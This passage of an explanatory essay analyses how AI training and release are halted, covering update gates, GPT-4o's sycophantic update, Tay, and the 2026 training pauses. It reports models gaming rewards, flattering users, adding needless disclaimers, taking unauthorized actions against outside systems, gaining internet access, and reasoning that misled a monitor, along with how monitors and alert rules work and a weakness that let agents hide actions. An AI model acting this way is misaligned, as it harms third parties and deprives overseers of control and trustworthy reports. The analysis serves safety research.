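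The shortfall is small, possibly a single attempt, since the published percentages fit a test of 22 tasks with two attempts each. The prompt is better evidence of overfitting than the score. Wang and colleagues also report that their own company's method did best at every stage. They credit its rule of rejecting any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. But the methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the rule's effect.

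Test cases become less reliable as they are reused, so it helps to replace them regularly. ESCROW reduces the problem by drawing fresh samples and excluding cases it has just shown to the model that rewrites the instructions. Pioneer Agent also tests each candidate on the previous round's cases, which protects earlier fixes but reuses those cases.

### Harm that appears after release

Some faults show only in how people respond, as OpenAI found in 2025 when users complained that an update had made GPT-4o flatter them. A programmer may accept code that looks right and discover the bug two weeks later. By then, a company that updates its model every five hours could have released 67 more versions, all trained partly on the reward the model received because the programmer kept that code.

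Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future versions to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. A breaker that depends on user reactions would therefore take longer to detect a decline in performance.

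Small losses are hard to detect even when users react at once. Suppose 10% of requests lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, and each new version raises this rate by 0.03 percentage points. An A/B test of consecutive versions would need about 16 million requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. After a week and 34 versions, the rate would have risen by a full percentage point. A comparison with a copy frozen at the start of the week could detect that rise with about 15,000 requests per version.

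### Useful updates refused

The clearest evidence of what a strict gate costs comes from Ariq and Shahid's experiment, in which a classifier learned from five groups of people in turn:

| Method | Final accuracy | Accuracy lost on groups after their best score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 93.04% | 1.01 points |
| CABA, limit 0.05 | 88.48% | 0.00 points |
| CABA, limit 0.02 | 86.17% | 0.02 points |
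| No updates after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 points |

The final accuracy covers all five groups, so it already includes any forgetting. The gate prevented a loss of about one point but lowered final average accuracy by 4.56 points. It allowed just under half the improvement that unrestricted learning achieved. Ariq and Shahid present this as a trade-off, which might be worthwhile where an old skill matters far more than a new one.

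Shu and colleagues' results on strictness are less conclusive. The final pass rate was 74.8% with no tolerance for losses in any category, 76.2% with a tolerance of 5%, and 74.3% with no effective floor. The first and last results differ from the 5% result by three and four cases out of 210, and the intervals overlap widely.

Category floors can reject many updates by chance. Suppose each of three categories has 70 cases, the starting version passes 56 of them, and an equally good update gives a different result on seven. The update falls below the floor if it fails at least five of those seven, which happens 23% of the time in each category. Across all three categories, the gate would reject the update 54% of the time. More test cases would help, but testing in ESCROW already costs ten to a hundred times as much as all the other steps combined, which limits testing to a few hundred cases.

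A gate that measures change but not correctness can also preserve mistakes. Ariq and Shahid warn that it must not block corrections to harmful behavior, and they call for explicit exceptions that a person has to authorize. Composer's questions are an example of where this could matter. If CABA had compared each new version with one that had already learned to avoid risky edits, it would have counted the return to editing as unwanted change and held back the repair.

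## Halts decided by people: Tay, GPT-4o and the training pauses of 2026

Cursor relies largely on automated tests to stop a bad version of Composer. At Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, people have halted AI systems on their own judgment, sometimes while the usual measures looked good.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to talk like a young American, on Twitter and some messaging services. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. These public posts were the signal to halt, and Microsoft shut Tay down after about 16 hours.

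The evidence only partly supports the common account that Tay learned abuse from its users. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Tay also wrote offensive replies without that command. These may have come from earlier conversations or from the public data Microsoft used to build it. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not give enough technical detail to settle the question.

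Freezing Tay's learning would have kept it from picking up more abuse, but it would have gone on repeating what users typed. Shutting Tay down stopped both and caused little disruption, because nobody depended on it. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious use. A week later, Tay came back online by accident during testing and posted a stream of odd messages until Microsoft took it down again.

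### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trained and tested each new version of GPT-4o separately before replacing the old one, so the model did not learn continuously. During training, the model wrote answers, several reward signals scored them, and the learning process made high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to improve the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

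Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If one change reduces the main signal's weight to 70%, the flattering answer still scores 0.1 points lower, so training continues to discourage flattery. If a second change reduces the weight to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher and training starts to encourage flattery.

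OpenAI tested the new version in four ways:

- Automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, focused mostly on harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version.
- In-house experts talked to the model, and some of them said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

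None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the experts' impressions and released the update.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation), which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback ended about five days after the release began.

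Freezing learning would not have helped, because the released version of GPT-4o had already stopped learning. OpenAI could only have withheld the release or rolled it out more slowly. With a week-long rollout, most users would still have had the old version on Sunday.

### Why an engagement breaker would have stayed silent

The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, so a good result on that measure mostly confirmed that the training had worked. By contrast, Cursor had not trained Composer to raise the editing rate, which was the measure that exposed the model's fault.

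A breaker that monitored the same ratings after release would have had the same weakness. Suppose users gave a thumbs-up to 80% of the answers they rated before the update. If the new version did real harm in one conversation out of 100, and every affected user gave a thumbs-down, but the share rose to 82% in the other 99, the overall share would be 81.2%, still higher than before. In practice, the harmful conversations might raise the share further, because a person whose bad decision ChatGPT has just praised may well give a thumbs-up.

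OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That makes sense for training, but long-term satisfaction is as slow to measure for a chatbot as for a recommendation system, and OpenAI needed an answer within days.

### When testers disagree with the metrics

OpenAI now says it will block a release if proxy measures or testers' impressions point to problems with the model's behavior, even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this fault, and testers' impressions are useful for finding faults that nobody has yet thought to measure.

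But testers can also be wrong. Suppose 10 out of 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers have doubts about 8 of these and about 18 of the 90 good ones. If OpenAI blocked all 26, only 31% of the blocks would be justified, because it would stop 8 bad updates and delay 18 good ones.

This may still be worthwhile, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and in this example a serious fault is three times as likely when testers have doubts. The least disruptive response is usually to find out what the testers noticed and build a test for it, which might delay the release by only a few days. OpenAI describes one occasion when testers' doubts were right. It does not say how often testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't estimate how many good releases the new policy will delay.

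### Pauses that followed unauthorized actions

The training pauses of 2026 had a different cause. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. Neither company paused because of falling scores, and a model that cheats or exceeds its authority to finish a task may even score higher than one that gives up.

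OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the company's summer pauses. OpenAI cites the July incident and evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers Anthropic's pauses and two earlier interventions. The table also includes OpenAI's pause in September. A training environment is a simulated task with a rule for scoring the model's attempts.

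| Company and time | Signal | What stopped | Duration | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A model learned to game its rewards | One training run, which went back to an earlier version | Three days of training lost | Changes to the environments |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty environments appeared faster than staff could review them | All changes to production environments | About a month | New certification for every repaired environment |
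| OpenAI, summer | Unauthorized actions, and Astra's possible abilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | The same | The largest planned run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorized actions | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | A new monitor or a manual review |
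| OpenAI, September | A model in training gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | Additional safeguards |

Anthropic's February rollback is the closest of these to a circuit breaker on learning. The model had begun to write notes to a "reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It also added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. A breaker triggered by falling reward would probably have missed these behaviors, as it would have missed Composer's habit of asking questions. Anthropic returned to a version from before the behavior appeared and changed the environments so that the model would not learn it again.

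In April, Anthropic halted changes to its training environments rather than updates to a model. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use and returned each faulty one to use only after it was repaired. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

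### What a training pause can fix

Stopping a training run also stops the model from acting in that run, whereas a frozen spam filter keeps filtering mail. This mattered in the summer because the immediate danger came from what the models did with their tools. OpenAI therefore also stopped its researchers from running frontier models in research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume.

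Anthropic similarly wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 31 August, it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others needed a newer version of the monitor.

It is less certain that learning had caused the behavior. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulated tests, the trained model was willing to attack outside systems and tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, it had not misbehaved as much. This is good evidence that flawed rewards can produce dangerous behavior, but the experiment concentrated flawed tasks that a normal training run would mix with sound ones. Anthropic doubts that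 cheating in training is the only cause.

In Anthropic's most worrying incident, a model explained away evidence that its actions were real. In a later assessment, the company found no single root cause for these reasoning errors. Such errors did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and adding environments designed to improve the model's behavior reduced them. If that reduction holds in real use, a long halt to learning would also delay fixing the errors. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how serious the problem was.

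### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August statement also introduced a rule for alarms during training. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

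If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In OpenAI's description, people have to carry out the pause, though Fortune (2026) calls it automatic.

The investigators keep false alarms to a number people can handle. If the detectors raised one false flag per ten million tokens, a run of a trillion tokens would produce 100,000 of them. If the investigators dismissed 99.9% of those, people would still receive 100.

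OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference (running the model) that it covers, though the share varies widely between workloads. If inference accounts for half of a training run's computing, an extra 20% on that half adds 10% to the whole run.

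### How the default changes the two errors

The rule matters only for alerts that people can't resolve in time. Suppose OpenAI gets 100 top-priority alerts, 10 real and 90 false. If the teams correctly identify 60% of each kind within 30 minutes, 4 real and 36 false alerts remain unresolved.

| Outcome | Continue unless the alert proves true | Pause unless the alert proves false |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations paused | 6 | 10 |
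| Real violations that continue | 4 | 0 |
| Needless pauses | 0 | 36 |
| False alarms without a pause | 90 | 54 |

The default to pause stops four more real violations but causes 36 needless pauses, or nine for each violation. It is worthwhile if letting one violation continue does more harm than nine needless pauses. If the teams could resolve 90% of alerts in time, the default would stop one more violation and cause nine needless pauses. The ratio would be the same, but better investigation would have prevented most of the needless pauses.

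More generally, let p be the probability that an alert is real after the investigation, F the cost of a needless pause and M the cost of letting a violation continue. Pausing has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (F + M). OpenAI doesn't define "conclusively", but suppose it means 95% certainty. The teams may then continue only if p is below 5%, which is the right threshold if a missed violation costs 19 times as much as a needless pause. A rule that required 95% certainty before pausing would make sense only if a needless pause cost 19 times as much as a missed violation.

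There is a good case for OpenAI's choice. Engineers can usually restart a training run from a saved version, so a needless pause mainly wastes time and leaves computers idle, whereas nobody can reliably undo an intrusion into another organization's systems. However, the August statement doesn't include figures for how often alerts are false or how long a pause lasts, so outsiders can't calculate how the losses from pausing compare with the harm it prevents.

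The default also can't help when people mistakenly dismiss a real alert. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments, which kept flawed environments in use for longer, and it is now making flags harder to dismiss. OpenAI faces a similar risk, because a team that wants to continue an expensive run has a reason to call the alert false. Automated reviewers can make this mistake too. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that read models' reasoning missed the most worrying incident because the reasoning was misleading.

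In its evaluations, Anthropic uses a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and then alerts a person. A false alarm ends only one task, not a whole training run, so more mistakes are acceptable. In training, however, a model that loses reward whenever the monitor reacts may learn to evade it. Anthropic says it modified the training version of the monitor to avoid creating this incentive.

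OpenAI's monitor can also stop tasks automatically in the released Astra, and the company warns that it may interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue. A task sent through the API ends instead, so a false alarm is more disruptive there.

### How fast the monitor works

Under the 30-minute rule, up to an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If the teams had then used their full 30 minutes, the pause would still have come more than 29 hours before the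 breach.

A replay of a known incident is an easy test, because the engineers already knew what the system had to find. It also can't show whether people would have responded in time. The September incident is better evidence because it happened during a live training run. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Still, it was a single incident, and a faster attack could do damage within the hour the rule allows.

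### The September pause and its end

Reports differ on what prompted OpenAI's pause in September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report published by KQED, says the decision came hours after a disclosure on 25 September that agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead links the pause to the model that gained internet access in September.

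The length of the pause is also unclear. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September, five days before the decision the Associated Press describes. OpenAI may be counting from an earlier, narrower stop.

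OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. During the pause, it used teams of its own AI agents to look for ways out of the training systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, so they did not return to the conditions in which the incident had occurred.

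On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This applies the logic of the 30-minute rule to a whole run, because developers would have to show why it was safe to continue instead of training until somebody found a reason to stop. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this and acknowledged that such documents could not easily match the rigor of those used in aviation or nuclear power.

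By 18 November, the pause had been over for nearly seven weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says frontier training still runs without live internet access and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release. The company also lists holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as one way it slows down when it needs more time.

OpenAI mostly decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak, and asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organizations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions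 from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.
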